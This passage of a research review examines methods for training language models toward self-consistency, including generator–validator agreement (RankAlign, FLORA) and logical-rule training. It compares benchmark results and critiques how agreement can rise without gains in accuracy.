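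Alpaca-7B, a smaller version of the model, is a harder test of the account. The table shows its scores before and after training.

| Alpaca-7B | Agreement | Generator score | Validator accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 50.4% → 86.4% | 39.3% → 36.9% | 53.9% → 62.3% |
| Plan arithmetic | 52.9% → 77.9% | 14.6% → 19.6% | 76.3% → 72.7% |
| Question answering | 68.5% → 75.6% | 62.6% → 50.4% | 59.8% → 75.3% |
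| Style transfer | 60.7% → 82.2% | 61.2% → 59.8% | 63.1% → 75.4% |
| Prompt prioritisation | 58.3% → 64.8% | 46% → 50% | 84.4% → 90.8% |
| Harmful questions | 58.1% → 71.2% | 73.3% → 79.6% | 82.4% → 85.1% |

Agreement rose on every task, and so did the average of the generator and validator scores, but the generator got worse on three of the six tasks and the validator on one. Li and colleagues suggest that a weak model's agreed answers are still too poor to learn from. This fits the arithmetic results, where filtering raised the share of right answers in the generator's data only from 39.3% to 42.7% and the generator did not improve. But on question answering, the generator lost 12 points and the validator gained 15, even though filtering made the data slightly better, from 0.49 to 0.51. Poor data might explain why the generator didn't improve on that task, but not why it lost so much. Agreement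 on question answering rose by seven points, so measuring agreement alone would have missed both the generator's loss and the validator's gain.

Later work supports the idea that a model can produce useful training data by checking its own output. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) reports that a model did worse on two versions of a coding benchmark after training on its own unfiltered code, but improved after training on code it had verified. Generating more candidates and checking them more strictly generally helped. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), a model trained for two rounds on outputs that had passed a verifier. The training did not make its outputs worse, and the best performance they allowed rose in both rounds, but the second gain was only about a quarter of the first on the easier problems and just over half on the harder ones. Diminishing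 returns seem normal even with dependable checking, whereas the loss in plan arithmetic suggests a fault in what the validator was checking.

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, retested an adapted version of the method on newer Gemma and Qwen models. They used fixed sets of candidate answers instead of answers the model had just written, and counted a pair as agreeing when the generator's and validator's scores were both above or both below average. After correcting for how common the wording was, they measured how often the generator scored a right answer higher than a wrong one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

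On Python exercises, Qwen-3.5-9B improved from 65.7% to 92.6%. On prompts with strict formatting instructions, Gemma-2-9B fell from 78.2% to 58.7%, though that test had only 20 prompts. The method beat the untrained model in five of six combinations of task and model, but ordinary fine-tuning without the agreement filter did better in all six. That fine-tuning used answers labelled as right or wrong, which Li and colleagues did not use. When such labels are available, discarding the examples on which generator and validator disagree may remove those the model could learn most from.

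## Aligning the scores a model gives when generating and when checking

Li and colleagues tested whether a model accepts the answer it has just given, but not how it judges the other answers it could have given. In 2025 Rodriguez and colleagues set a stricter standard and introduced a training method called RankAlign. For each of many candidate answers, they record the probability that the model generates it and the probability that the model says "Yes" when asked to check it. They measure agreement as the correlation between these two scores.

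Each score is a log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], which is 0 for a probability of 50%, about 2.2 for 90% and about 4.6 for 99%. The researchers multiply correlations by 100, so 100 means the two scores rise together in a straight line. The old and new standards can give very different results. After fine-tuning on trivia answers that had passed an agreement filter, the small model Gemma-2-2B confirmed 99.9% of its own answers, up from 80.9%, but the correlation rose only from 19.4 to 20.1.

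### The ranking loss

Suppose a model has to complete the sentence "Poodles are a kind of ...". The candidates include "dogs", "mammals" and "furniture", and the validator's question for the second is "Do you think poodles are mammals?" RankAlign takes two candidates whose generator scores differ by at least a set margin. Call the one with the higher generator score w and the other l. Leaving out a scaling constant, the loss is

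L = −log σ(log P(Yes | w) − log P(Yes | l))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the validator is much more likely to output "Yes" for w than for l. It therefore trains the validator to follow the generator's order, without reference to which answers are correct.

If w is "mammals" and l is "furniture", the loss correctly pushes the validator to score "mammals" higher. But if w is "dogs" and l is "mammals", both answers are right, and the generator scores "dogs" higher only because people say it more often. If the validator gives "dogs" a 90% chance of being right and "mammals" 95%, the loss is about 0.72 (with natural logarithms). It would fall to about 0.44 if the validator's confidence in "mammals" dropped to 50%, so the training would reward the validator for lowering its confidence in a correct answer.

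### Agreement and accuracy after RankAlign

The researchers tested four tasks. Category membership is the poodle task. In word substitution, the model finds a word that could replace another in a given sentence, such as "transpire" for "happen". In LAMBADA, it predicts the next word of a passage, and in TriviaQA, it answers trivia questions.

The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. For the first two tasks, the validator column gives the ROC score, the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one. The other two tasks had only right answers, so the column gives recall, the share of them that the validator accepted. The reciprocal rank is an average over questions, where a question scores 100 if the right answer is the generator's most probable one, 50 if it is second and 10 if it is tenth.

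| Task and model | Correlation | Validator | Right answer in generator's top 100 | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category membership, Gemma | 76.4 → 94.2 | ROC 97.0 → 93.5 | 83.7% → 83.8% | 19.4 → 22.1 |
| Category membership, Llama | 78.5 → 95.0 | ROC 95.9 → 93.5 | 84.7% → 83.9% | 9.7 → 8.7 |
| Word substitution, Gemma | 58.4 → 76.6 | ROC 86.1 → 87.0 | 77.7% → 51.1% | 17.9 → 0.02 |
| Word substitution, Llama | 53.8 → 80.0 | ROC 81.6 → 89.7 | 76.2% → 51.6% | 23.6 → 0.2 |
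| LAMBADA, Gemma | 6.1 → 60.0 | Recall 90.8% → 67.7% | 99.3% → 94.8% | 79.0 → 52.9 |
| LAMBADA, Llama | 9.3 → 54.4 | Recall 84.6% → 78.8% | 99.8% → 99.8% | 80.5 → 78.5 |
| TriviaQA, Gemma | 19.4 → 56.8 | Recall 63.7% → 39.8% | 88.6% → 44.5% | 52.8 → 9.6 |
| TriviaQA, Llama | 13.0 → 70.0 | Recall 100% → 5.0% | 86.8% → 86.0% | 47.3 → 47.6 |

Agreement rose a lot in every case. On category membership it became nearly perfect, while the generator did about as well as before and the validator became slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, the task closest to factual knowledge, Gemma's correlation nearly tripled, but its generator became far less accurate. Its reciprocal rank fell from about 0.5, the score for always ranking the right answer second, to about 0.1, the score for always ranking it tenth.

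Llama lost almost no generator accuracy on TriviaQA, LAMBADA or category membership, so the damage to Gemma was not inevitable, but on word substitution Llama lost as much as Gemma. The researchers also tested an instruction-trained version of Llama on two of the tasks, and it did better. The share of right answers in its top 100 stayed at about 75% on word substitution and fell only from 92.2% to 91.3% on TriviaQA.

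After training, the validators of both Llama models rejected nearly all the right answers on TriviaQA. Recall fell from 100% to 5% in one and from 64.3% to zero in the other. The first model may have had perfect recall before training only because it said "Yes" to everything. The ranking loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so all the "Yes" probabilities can fall together without increasing the loss. A lower threshold for acceptance might restore the recall. But when asked a plain yes-or-no question, the trained models would usually reject a right answer.

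The loss contains only validator probabilities, so the harm to Gemma's generator must be a side effect of changing parameters that both roles share. In a further experiment, the researchers added a reference term, which measures each "Yes" probability relative to that of the untrained model. With this term, Gemma's correlation on TriviaQA was even higher (67.5), the right answer was in the generator's top 100 for 86.0% of questions, and the reciprocal rank was 45.4. The term removed most of the damage, although the validator was still trained to follow the generator's ranking.

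The researchers describe the overall effect of the reference term as neutral to negative. It did not improve generator accuracy on word substitution, and it lowered Llama's reciprocal rank on TriviaQA from 47.6 to 33.2. But the Gemma result shows that a model can reach high agreement on trivia questions without losing most of its ability to answer them.

### New words, new prompts and new tasks

In the category membership task, the gains in agreement carried over well to new words. The researchers tested this with words that had not appeared in training, so a model trained on corgis and dogs might have to judge hammers and tools. The correlation between Gemma's two scores rose from 75.9 before training to 93.3, almost the same as with a random split of the data. It rose from 53.0 to 85.5 among right answers alone, and from 32.5 to 86.9 among wrong answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct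 examples reached 82.2 overall but only 4.0 among right answers. Apparently, it taught the model to separate right answers from wrong ones without aligning its scores for different right answers.

Training on right answers alone also raised the correlation among wrong answers. For Gemma on category membership, it rose from 45.1 to 71.4, compared with 89.0 after training on both.

Changing the prompts weakened the effect of training but did not remove it. Training raised the correlation from 78.0 to 92.0 when the validator's question was changed slightly, and from 68.4 to 80.3 when the generator prompt began "I love poodles and other ...", with the item varying. The oddest pair had a generator prompt about something a teacher used to say and a validator prompt about what the model believed "deep down in your bones". For that pair, training raised the correlation from 53.6 to 76.6, the same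 level the untrained model had with the plain prompts.

Transfer between tasks was much less regular. The next table shows how training on one task changed the correlation on another, with Gemma's figure first and Llama's second. For LAMBADA and TriviaQA, the figures cover only correct answers.

| Trained on | Category membership | Word substitution | LAMBADA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category membership | +17.8 / +16.5 | +13.4 / +11.8 | −10.9 / +0.5 | +19.7 / +11.9 |
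| Word substitution | +4.5 / +6.5 | +18.2 / +26.2 | +7.8 / +0.6 | +17.6 / +14.6 |
| LAMBADA | −6.8 / −0.6 | −26.5 / −5.7 | +57.8 / +45.2 | −21.4 / −15.5 |
| TriviaQA | −20.3 / −0.3 | −18.6 / +15.3 | +1.9 / −0.6 | +37.4 / +50.7 |

Training on category membership or word substitution made both models 12 to 20 points more consistent on TriviaQA. This is good evidence of transfer, because knowing category facts, such as that poodles are dogs, does not help answer trivia questions. In the other direction, training on TriviaQA made Gemma less consistent on category membership and word substitution. The same training made Llama 15.3 points more consistent on word substitution and barely affected the other two tasks.

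The researchers suggest that LAMBADA and TriviaQA are harder and less focused, so training on them changes the model less systematically. They also considered whether the lack of wrong answers in those two training sets was the cause, but adding some made little difference. They say that training on LAMBADA and TriviaQA does transfer on Llama, but TriviaQA helped with only one of the other three tasks, and LAMBADA with none.

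All the figures in the cross-task table measure agreement. The researchers report accuracy for only one of the twelve transfers, from word substitution to category membership. In that transfer, the generator and validator scores matched more closely after training, but the answers did not improve. Generator accuracy hardly changed in either model, while the validator's ROC score fell from 97.0 to 91.5 for Gemma and stayed at about 96 for Llama.

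### Common and rare right answers

In 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues published a second method, FLORA (Frequency-corrected Learning of Ordered Rank Alignment), motivated by a flaw in the measure used in the first. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct answers to a question about a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart. A good validator should accept both with high confidence, but a good generator should produce "heart attack" far more often, because most people use that term. Similarly, a generator asked for an example of a noble gas will produce helium more often than oganesson. An answer can have a low generator score because it is wrong or just because it is rare, so raw generator scores should not match validator scores.

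*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* independently supports this. It compares two kinds of reward model, which score answers so that another model can learn from the scores. Reward models that take the score from a language model's own output probabilities rely more on superficial features of the wording than those that compute the score separately, and they often generalise worse.

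FLORA corrects for frequency by asking how likely the model would be to give the same answer if someone had asked for a wrong one. Let V be the probability that the validator accepts an answer. Let G be the probability that the generator gives it when asked for a right answer, and G′ the probability when asked for a wrong one. Rodriguez and colleagues imagine a rational model that, when asked for a right answer, only ever gives answers it believes to be right, and does the reverse when asked for a wrong one. Then

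G = V × a and G′ = (1 − V) × b

where a is how often, on average, the model gives this answer when it believes it to be right and b is how often it gives it as a wrong answer when it believes it to be wrong. Dividing one equation by the other gives

V/(1 − V) = (G/G′) × (b/a)

If the model's tendency to use a word does not depend on whether the word is a right answer, b/a is about 1. The validator's log-odds should then equal log G − log G′, the corrected generator score.

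For example, suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to helium being a noble gas and the same to xenon, but uses the word "helium" 40% of the time and "xenon" 2% of the time. The raw generator probabilities are 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018, so helium scores 20 times higher. When someone asks for a wrong answer, the probabilities are 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 and 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. The ratio G/G′ is 9 for both gases, which matches the validator's odds of 0.9/0.1.

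Real models are not rational in this sense, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot easily check whether b/a is close to 1. If it isn't, the correction can still work as long as b/a is the same for every answer to a question, because all the corrected scores then shift by the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. Rodriguez and colleagues also tried a correction that takes less compute, which subtracts the log-probability of the answer when no question is given.

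The researchers first applied both corrections without any training, mostly to Gemma-2-9B. One task was to write texts that follow strict instructions, such as an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets. The raw generator score ranked a right text above a wrong one 57.5% of the time, and the correction that needs less computation raised this to 81.0%. The generator score's correlation with the validator score rose from 16.3 to 44.0. When the task was to name a member of a category, the correlation rose from 31.5 to 50.0. The model's parameters had not changed, so part of its apparent contradiction came from how the researchers had measured it.

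The less compute-intensive correction did not always help. On Python exercises, which they tested with the larger Gemma-4-31B, it lowered the correlation from 34.1 to 22.4, while the correction based on asking for wrong answers raised it to 38.5.

### Training with the correction

FLORA then trains the generator to follow the validator, the reverse of what RankAlign does. Its ranking loss compares two answers to the same question. This loss is much like RankAlign's, but it uses the corrected generator score in place of the validator's probability, and the validator decides which answer should rank higher. Two further losses use answers labelled right or wrong. One makes the answers labelled right more probable, and the other trains the validator to give the correct verdicts. FLORA also discards any pair in which the validator's ranking would lower the score of an answer labelled right or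 raise the score of one labelled wrong.

The table shows the generator's ROC score followed by its correlation with the validator, on questions and categories left out of training. All methods use corrected scores in testing. FLORA-A subtracts the score the answer gets with no question, and FLORA-B subtracts the score it gets when the prompt asks for a wrong answer.

| Task and model | Untrained | Fine-tuning on labels | RankAlign | FLORA-A | FLORA-B |
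|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions, Gemma-2-9B | 78.2 / 35.5 | 74.4 / 29.5 | 74.9 / 29.9 | 85.1 / 62.8 | 60.8 / 34.4 |
| Strict instructions, Qwen-3.5-9B | 69.3 / 21.5 | 73.1 / 24.1 | 75.4 / 32.8 | 79.6 / 43.3 | 66.0 / 44.7 |
| Python, Gemma-4-31B | 72.9 / 22.4 | 84.5 / 28.5 | 86.9 / 40.9 | 92.2 / 66.8 | 94.2 / 76.3 |
| Python, Qwen-3.5-9B | 65.7 / 30.4 | 94.1 / 56.3 | 90.2 / 69.5 | 83.2 / 58.9 | 88.9 / 68.5 |
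| Category examples, Gemma-2-9B | 81.2 / 48.0 | 88.1 / 64.0 | 91.6 / 75.2 | 92.5 / 73.8 | 92.3 / 72.2 |
| Category examples, Qwen-3.5-9B | 73.5 / 42.9 | 82.6 / 48.6 | 88.2 / 70.4 | 87.3 / 69.4 | 88.2 / 69.4 |

The better version of FLORA had the highest ROC score in four of the six rows, tied for the highest in one, and scored below ordinary fine-tuning in one. It had the highest correlation in three. This comparison favors FLORA because the better version was chosen after seeing the results. On strict instructions, FLORA-B made the generator worse than it was with no training.

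The validators mostly improved too. On Python, the share of correct verdicts rose from 71.4% to 88.3% for Gemma with FLORA-B and from 65.3% to 78.3% for Qwen. Fine-tuning on labels did equally well for Qwen and achieved about half the gain for Gemma, so much of the improvement probably came from the labels. On category examples, the validators' accuracy fell by at most 2.5 points.

The Python results are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers changed the variable names in every correct solution to capital letters so that a generator would assign those solutions low probability. A model trained on labelled solutions could therefore raise its score on new exercises by rating solutions with capitalised names higher, without becoming better at judging code.

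### Was the target at fault?

Rodriguez and colleagues repeated the FLORA training without the frequency correction in the loss. They kept the labels, the pairing of answers to the same question and the correction in testing. On strict instructions, the correlation between Gemma's generating and checking scores rose from 35.5 to 61.1, but its ROC score, which measures how well the generator ranks right answers above wrong ones, only went from 78.2 to 78.5. With the correction in the loss, the correlation was about the same (62.8), but the ROC score reached 85.1.

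This is fairly direct evidence that a badly specified target can produce agreement without accuracy. The loss of accuracy on plan arithmetic in Li and colleagues' work may have had a similar cause, if the validator was accepting sums that broke a rule it had not been shown. But the test on strict instructions was small, and the 6.6-point difference is not much larger than the uncertainty in the two scores. On category examples, the correction added only 1.6 points to the ROC score and 0.7 to the correlation.

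A poor target can't fully explain RankAlign's failures. Gemma and Llama had the same target on TriviaQA, but only Gemma's generator became much less accurate. Adding a reference term then prevented most of that drop without correcting for frequency. In the new tests, RankAlign improved the generator's ROC score over the untrained model in five of six cases, and it also beat fine-tuning on labels in five. Agreement training with uncorrected scores can therefore improve a generator on questions it has not seen. The comparison with the earlier experiments is loose, though, because this baseline may have trained the generator, unlike the original RankAlign. The researchers list three differences between the baseline and FLORA, and the direction of training is not one of them.

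An earlier variant of RankAlign trained the generator to follow the validator on TriviaQA, using raw scores and no labels. Gemma's reciprocal rank fell from 52.8 to 17.0 and Llama's from 47.3 to 20.2. On category membership, the same variant raised Gemma's reciprocal rank from 19.4 to 43.1. Nobody has repeated the TriviaQA experiment with the corrected target. FLORA needs several candidate answers to each question, and most questions in the older tests had only a few. A corrected target might prevent the losses on TriviaQA, but the validator's scores may also have contained too little information about trivia to improve the generator.

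The new tests also measure success differently. The ROC score shows how well a generator ranks a fixed list of answers, including many it would almost never produce. Rodriguez and colleagues do not show that FLORA changes the generator's top answer, which is the one most users see. To show that agreement alone causes FLORA's gains, researchers would need to test another version without the labelled answers and score it on what the model writes.

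Even a perfect correction for frequency would only bring the generator into line with the validator. If the validator confidently accepted a false answer, the loss would push the generator towards that answer unless a label prevented it. The researchers tested only models whose validators had an ROC score above 65, and they chose tasks on which validators do better than generators. Validators don't always do better on factual questions. Davidson and colleagues found that the validator's advantage usually disappeared once a model had seen enough about a fact, and they argue that this is why an earlier test of the model Qwen-2 on Natural Questions found no gap. Aligning the generator with the validator would do little to improve its answers about such facts.

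## Training on logical rules and testing on other rules and facts

In the paraphrase and generator–validator experiments, researchers trained and tested each model on the same relation type. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) tested whether training transfers to other relation types. They trained models on a rule about negation, a rule about implication, or both, then scored every model on those two rules and a third.

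The models, called LoCo-LMs (for "logically consistent"), learn from human-written rules and facts, so most of this work trains on more than agreement. The exception is the version trained only on negation, whose rule requires opposite answers to a statement and its negation but doesn't specify which answer is right.

### The semantic loss

For example, one rule is that if an albatross is a bird, it is an animal. During training, the model gets two prompts, asking whether an albatross is a bird and whether it is an animal. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 90% for the first and 60% for the second. Treating the two answers as independent and multiplying their probabilities gives the probability of each combination.

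| Bird? | Animal? | Probability | Does the rule allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | Yes |
| Yes | No | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | No |
| No | Yes | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | Yes |
| No | No | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | Yes |

The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability of the allowed combinations:

L = −log(0.54 + 0.06 + 0.04) = −log 0.64 ≈ 0.45

Training could reduce this loss by raising the model's confidence that an albatross is an animal from 60% to 90%, which cuts the probability of the forbidden combination from 0.36 to 0.09. Lowering its confidence that an albatross is a bird from 90% to 22.5% would reduce the loss by the same amount. In *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, an earlier version of the paper, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024) warn that the loss can harm factual accuracy, because it is as low when the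 first statement is false as when both statements are true.

They therefore add known facts. Once the training data include the fact that an albatross is a bird, only the first row of the table is allowed. The loss becomes −log 0.54 ≈ 0.62 and reaches zero only if the model assigns probability 1 to both statements. Since −log 0.54 = −log 0.9 − log 0.6, this is the same as ordinary training on two labelled statements, with one label supplied by people and the other derived using the rule. As in Deductive Closure Training, the model is trained on the consequence of a fact.

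For negation, let *a* be the probability of "yes" to a statement and *b* the probability of "yes" to its negation. The rule allows only the combinations in which exactly one answer is "yes", and their total probability is a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b. This formula doesn't depend on whether the statement is true, so a model that confidently gets every answer backwards has a loss of zero.

The third version of the training combines the two rules with the known facts. If the data list the albatross as a bird, this version allows only one set of four answers: the albatross is a bird, it is an animal, and the negations of both statements are false.

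### Seven training subjects and 85 test subjects

The facts and rules come from BeliefBank, a collection of simple statements labelled true or false. The training set has 1,072 statements about seven subjects, including an albatross, an ant, a computer and a daffodil. The test set has 12,636 statements about 85 other subjects, mostly animals. BeliefBank also has 2,224 general implications. The researchers applied these to the seven training subjects to get about 14,000 specific implications. They held back 276 training statements that appear only as conclusions of the specific implications and trained on the other 796.

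They first tried this on Macaw, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters. About 90% of the statements are false, so a model could be right about 90% of the time by rejecting all of them. They therefore measured factual accuracy with an F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1. Training with the semantic loss raised this score from 0.81 to 0.96 on the test subjects, and raised the share of implications that held among the model's own answers from 0.83 to 0.99. ConCoRD, an older method that leaves the model unchanged and uses a separate logic program to correct contradictory answers, reached 0.91 on both measures.

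Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 796 statements scored 0.03, because the model learned to call nearly everything false. When both methods trained on a random 75% of all the labelled statements, including conclusions, ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.97 and the semantic loss 0.95, and both had a consistency of 0.98. The rules helped by filling in missing labels, and they had no advantage once most labels were available.

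### What training on one rule did for the others

The main comparison used Llama 2 7B. The table gives its scores on the BeliefBank test set, alongside those of two untrained models. Reverse implication swaps and negates the two parts of a rule, so "if something is a bird, it is an animal" becomes "if something is not an animal, it is not a bird". The columns marked "known" start from facts in BeliefBank, and those marked "own" start from the model's own answers. Each score is an average over four prompts, which ask for true or false, yes or no, correct or incorrect, and right or wrong.

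| Training | Factual F1 | Implication (known) | Reverse (known) | Negation | Implication (own) | Reverse (own) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| None, with solved examples in the prompt | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| None, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Labelled facts only | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
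| Negation | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| Implication | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Both rules | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| None (Llama 2 70B) | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| None (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Both rules (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Training on implication alone raised the factual score from 0.27 to 0.98 on subjects that were not in the training set. The model can't have done this by accepting everything, because most of the statements are false. Yet its agreement on negation fell from 0.34 to 0.01, so it almost always gave a statement and its negation the same answer. If it accepted "a zebra is an animal", it would normally accept "a zebra is not an animal" too, which a model that believed zebras were animals would reject. Calanzone and colleagues expected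 agreement on negation to fall, since the implication rule doesn't involve negation. Even so, a factual score of 0.98 is poor evidence of belief when all the test statements have the same form.

The low starting score also exaggerates how much the model learned. Llama 2 scored 0.27 with a bare instruction but 0.53 with two solved examples in the prompt. On another dataset, more than half of its answers to yes-or-no prompts were neither yes nor no. The model probably already knew that zebras are animals, and much of the gain may have come from learning to answer in the required form.

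After negation training, the model's factual score fell from 0.27 to 0.22, although the paper's text reports a 19% gain, and its consistency with its own answers on implication fell from 0.45 to 0.14. Even agreement on negation rose only from 0.34 to 0.48 on average, and it depended heavily on the answer words. It was 0.92 with true/false and 1.00 with yes/no, apparently the answer words used in training, but 0.01 with correct/incorrect and 0.00 with right/wrong. With the last two pairs, the factual score was also zero, so the model accepted virtually none of the true statements. It still got a perfect score on reverse implication with those pairs, so the rise in the overall reverse implication score from 0.47 to 0.72 is hard to credit to better reasoning.

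Even with the yes/no prompt, the model may have collapsed into accepting every plain statement and rejecting every negated one, whatever the subject, which would satisfy the negation rule. Its agreement on negation with that prompt was perfect, but its factual score was only 0.44. It also never answered "no" or "false" to any of 2,635 plain statements from another dataset. Those statements were all true, but the untrained model had rejected two-thirds of them with the true/false prompt. This version of the training used agreement without known facts, and its results fit causal Goodhart well because agreement became perfect on a trained prompt while the model remained bad at telling true statements from false ones.

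Training on both rules gave the most even results. Agreement on negation reached 0.82 and the factual score reached 0.75, and both were fairly similar across all four pairs of answer words. Reverse implication improved from 0.47 to 0.84. It was not a trained rule, but it follows from the two that were, because if a model's answers satisfy both rules for "bird" and "animal" and for their negations, they also satisfy the reverse rule. The gain therefore shows that the model could apply the two trained rules together to new subjects, which is narrower transfer than learning an unrelated rule.

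Adding negation to implication also lowered the factual score from 0.98 to 0.75. The model was still sensitive to the prompt. On the training subjects, its agreement on negation was 0.85 with the usual instructions but 0.57 with prompts that gave solved examples. All three versions became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity rising from 52 to between 62 and 67. Ordinary fine-tuning on labelled facts raised it to 117.

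### Broader categories and longer proofs

In a second experiment, Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on both rules for six broad categories (human, dog, cat, mammal, car and boat). The facts came from ConceptNet, a large database of everyday knowledge. They tested the model on 432 narrower categories that share properties with the broad ones, as a breed of dog shares most properties of dogs.

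The factual score rose from 0.21 to 0.72, and agreement on negation rose from 0.26 to 0.42. Consistency with the model's own answers rose from 0.63 to 0.80 on implication but fell from 0.84 to 0.59 on reverse implication. The same loss had improved reverse implication on BeliefBank, so training does not reliably improve consistency even on a rule that follows from the trained ones.

The researchers also tested the BeliefBank models, without further training, on EntailmentBank, a set of 302 short proofs in everyday language. In one proof, the ice melts and melting is a phase change, so the ice undergoes a phase change. Phase changes do not alter mass, so its mass stays the same. The table shows, for the shallowest and deepest levels tested, how often the model avoided the error of accepting all the premises of a step but rejecting its conclusion.

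| Training on BeliefBank | Depth 1 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Negation | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Implication | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Both rules | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Implication training seems to have transferred very well to new facts and longer chains, but every statement in this test is true, and a model that accepts every statement can't violate an implication. The implication-trained model rejected none of the 2,635 statements with the yes/no prompt and only 194 with the true/false prompt. It may have recognised that they were true, as it mostly did on BeliefBank, but a test without false statements can't confirm this.

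The model trained on both rules accepted 79% of these true statements with the yes/no prompt, up from 45% before training, and 33% with the true/false prompt, up from 23%. The number it rejected did not fall with either prompt. The whole gain came from statements on which the untrained model had given no usable answer, so the training may have taught the model to answer in the right format without changing its judgement of any scientific fact.

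### Fact-checking with "and", "or" and "not"

In *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2024) trained models on a wider set of logical forms. A query could contain one fact (p), its negation (not p), or two facts joined by "and" or "or". The prompt also supplied relevant facts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. A model is consistent if its verdict on a combined query follows from its separate verdicts on the parts. For example, if it accepts p and rejects q, it should reject "p and q" and accept "p or q".

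The researchers fine-tuned the models on all these forms with the correct verdicts and report that consistency rose by an average of 14%. The slides for the paper *Logical consistency of large language models in fact-checking* give the following results for Llama 2 13B on the three datasets, which are built from Freebase, NELL and Wiki.

| Dataset and query | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
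| Freebase, p and its negation | 0.90 → 0.93 | 0.81 → 0.86 |
| Freebase, p and q | 0.61 → 0.93 | 0.67 → 0.83 |
| Freebase, p or q | 0.73 → 0.76 | 0.73 → 0.97 |
| NELL, p and its negation | 0.88 → 0.97 | 0.76 → 0.93 |
| NELL, p and q | 0.38 → 0.89 | 0.69 → 0.88 |
| NELL, p or q | 0.73 → 0.76 | 0.73 → 0.94 |
| Wiki, p and its negation | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.92 → 0.93 |

Accuracy and consistency both rose or held steady in every row, but often by very different amounts. On "or" queries, consistency rose by 24 and 21 points while accuracy rose by only 3. On "and" queries, accuracy rose much more than consistency. So even training on correct answers can make a model far more consistent on one form of query but only slightly more accurate.

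According to the slides, fine-tuning on one dataset can improve results on others and on queries with more logical operators, which is evidence that the training transfers to new facts and harder queries. The longer queries still use "and", "or" and "not", so they test whether a model can apply the trained rules repeatedly, not whether it has learned others. Because the prompt supplies relevant facts, the gains may come more from reasoning about the text than from knowledge stored in the parameters. Larger models may need only instructions in the prompt, according to the slides, while smaller ones need fine-tuning.

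### Negation and paraphrase

Neither these experiments nor Elazar and colleagues' BERT experiment trained a model on paraphrases and then tested it on negation or implication.

Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, ran a test closer to the reverse. They gave BERT extra training on two tasks built from ordinary Wikipedia text. In the first, BERT read a sentence and predicted whether the next one would contain a negation. In the second, it had to distinguish the real next sentence from a version with a negation added or removed. For example, "The computer screen stayed blank" should be followed by "It didn't display any images", not "It displayed some images."

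They then tested BERT on CondaQA, a set of questions about passages that contain a negation. Each passage also appears in edited versions, including one that paraphrases the negated sentence and one that removes the negation. The table shows how often BERT answered a question correctly for both the original passage and the edited one.

| Model and extra training | Original and paraphrase | Original and negation removed |
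|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, none | 40.5% | 14.1% |
| BERT-base, predicting a negation | 45.9% | 12.0% |
| BERT-base, choosing the next sentence | 44.2% | 13.7% |
| BERT-large, none | 45.7% | 13.6% |
| BERT-large, predicting a negation | 41.1% | 24.0% |
| BERT-large, choosing the next sentence | 45.2% | 25.5% |

BERT-large became much better at handling the removal of a negation but no better at handling paraphrases, and one of the training tasks made it worse at them. BERT-base showed the opposite pattern. Fluri and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they prompted GPT-4. These results suggest that the two abilities can change separately, though BERT is an old, small model and its extra training did not reward agreement between answers. A direct test would measure how well a model handles negation and implication before and after paraphrase training, preferably on facts left out of that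 training.

### Logical consistency in newer models

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, July 2026) reports results for several much stronger models. Its benchmark has 350 families of questions, each with a base question and four reformulations. The reformulations include double negation, the passive voice and the contrapositive (the same as reverse implication). For example, double negation turns "Is it true that cats are mammals?" into "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" A family counts as consistent only if the model answers all five questions correctly, so the score also measures accuracy.

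GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly, but it answered all five questions correctly in only 86.6% of families. With its reasoning effort set to high, it answered only 92.9% of the base questions correctly, but still got all five right in 86.6% of families. Although that share didn't change overall, it changed a lot within individual categories, which had 50 families each.

| Category | GPT-5.4, no reasoning | GPT-5.4, high reasoning |
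|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | 86% | 100% |
| Syllogisms | 94% | 94% |
| De Morgan's laws (negating "and" and "or") | 100% | 100% |
| Quantifiers ("all" and "some") | 92% | 20% |
| Inference in several steps | 100% | 100% |
| Nested negation | 50% | 94% |
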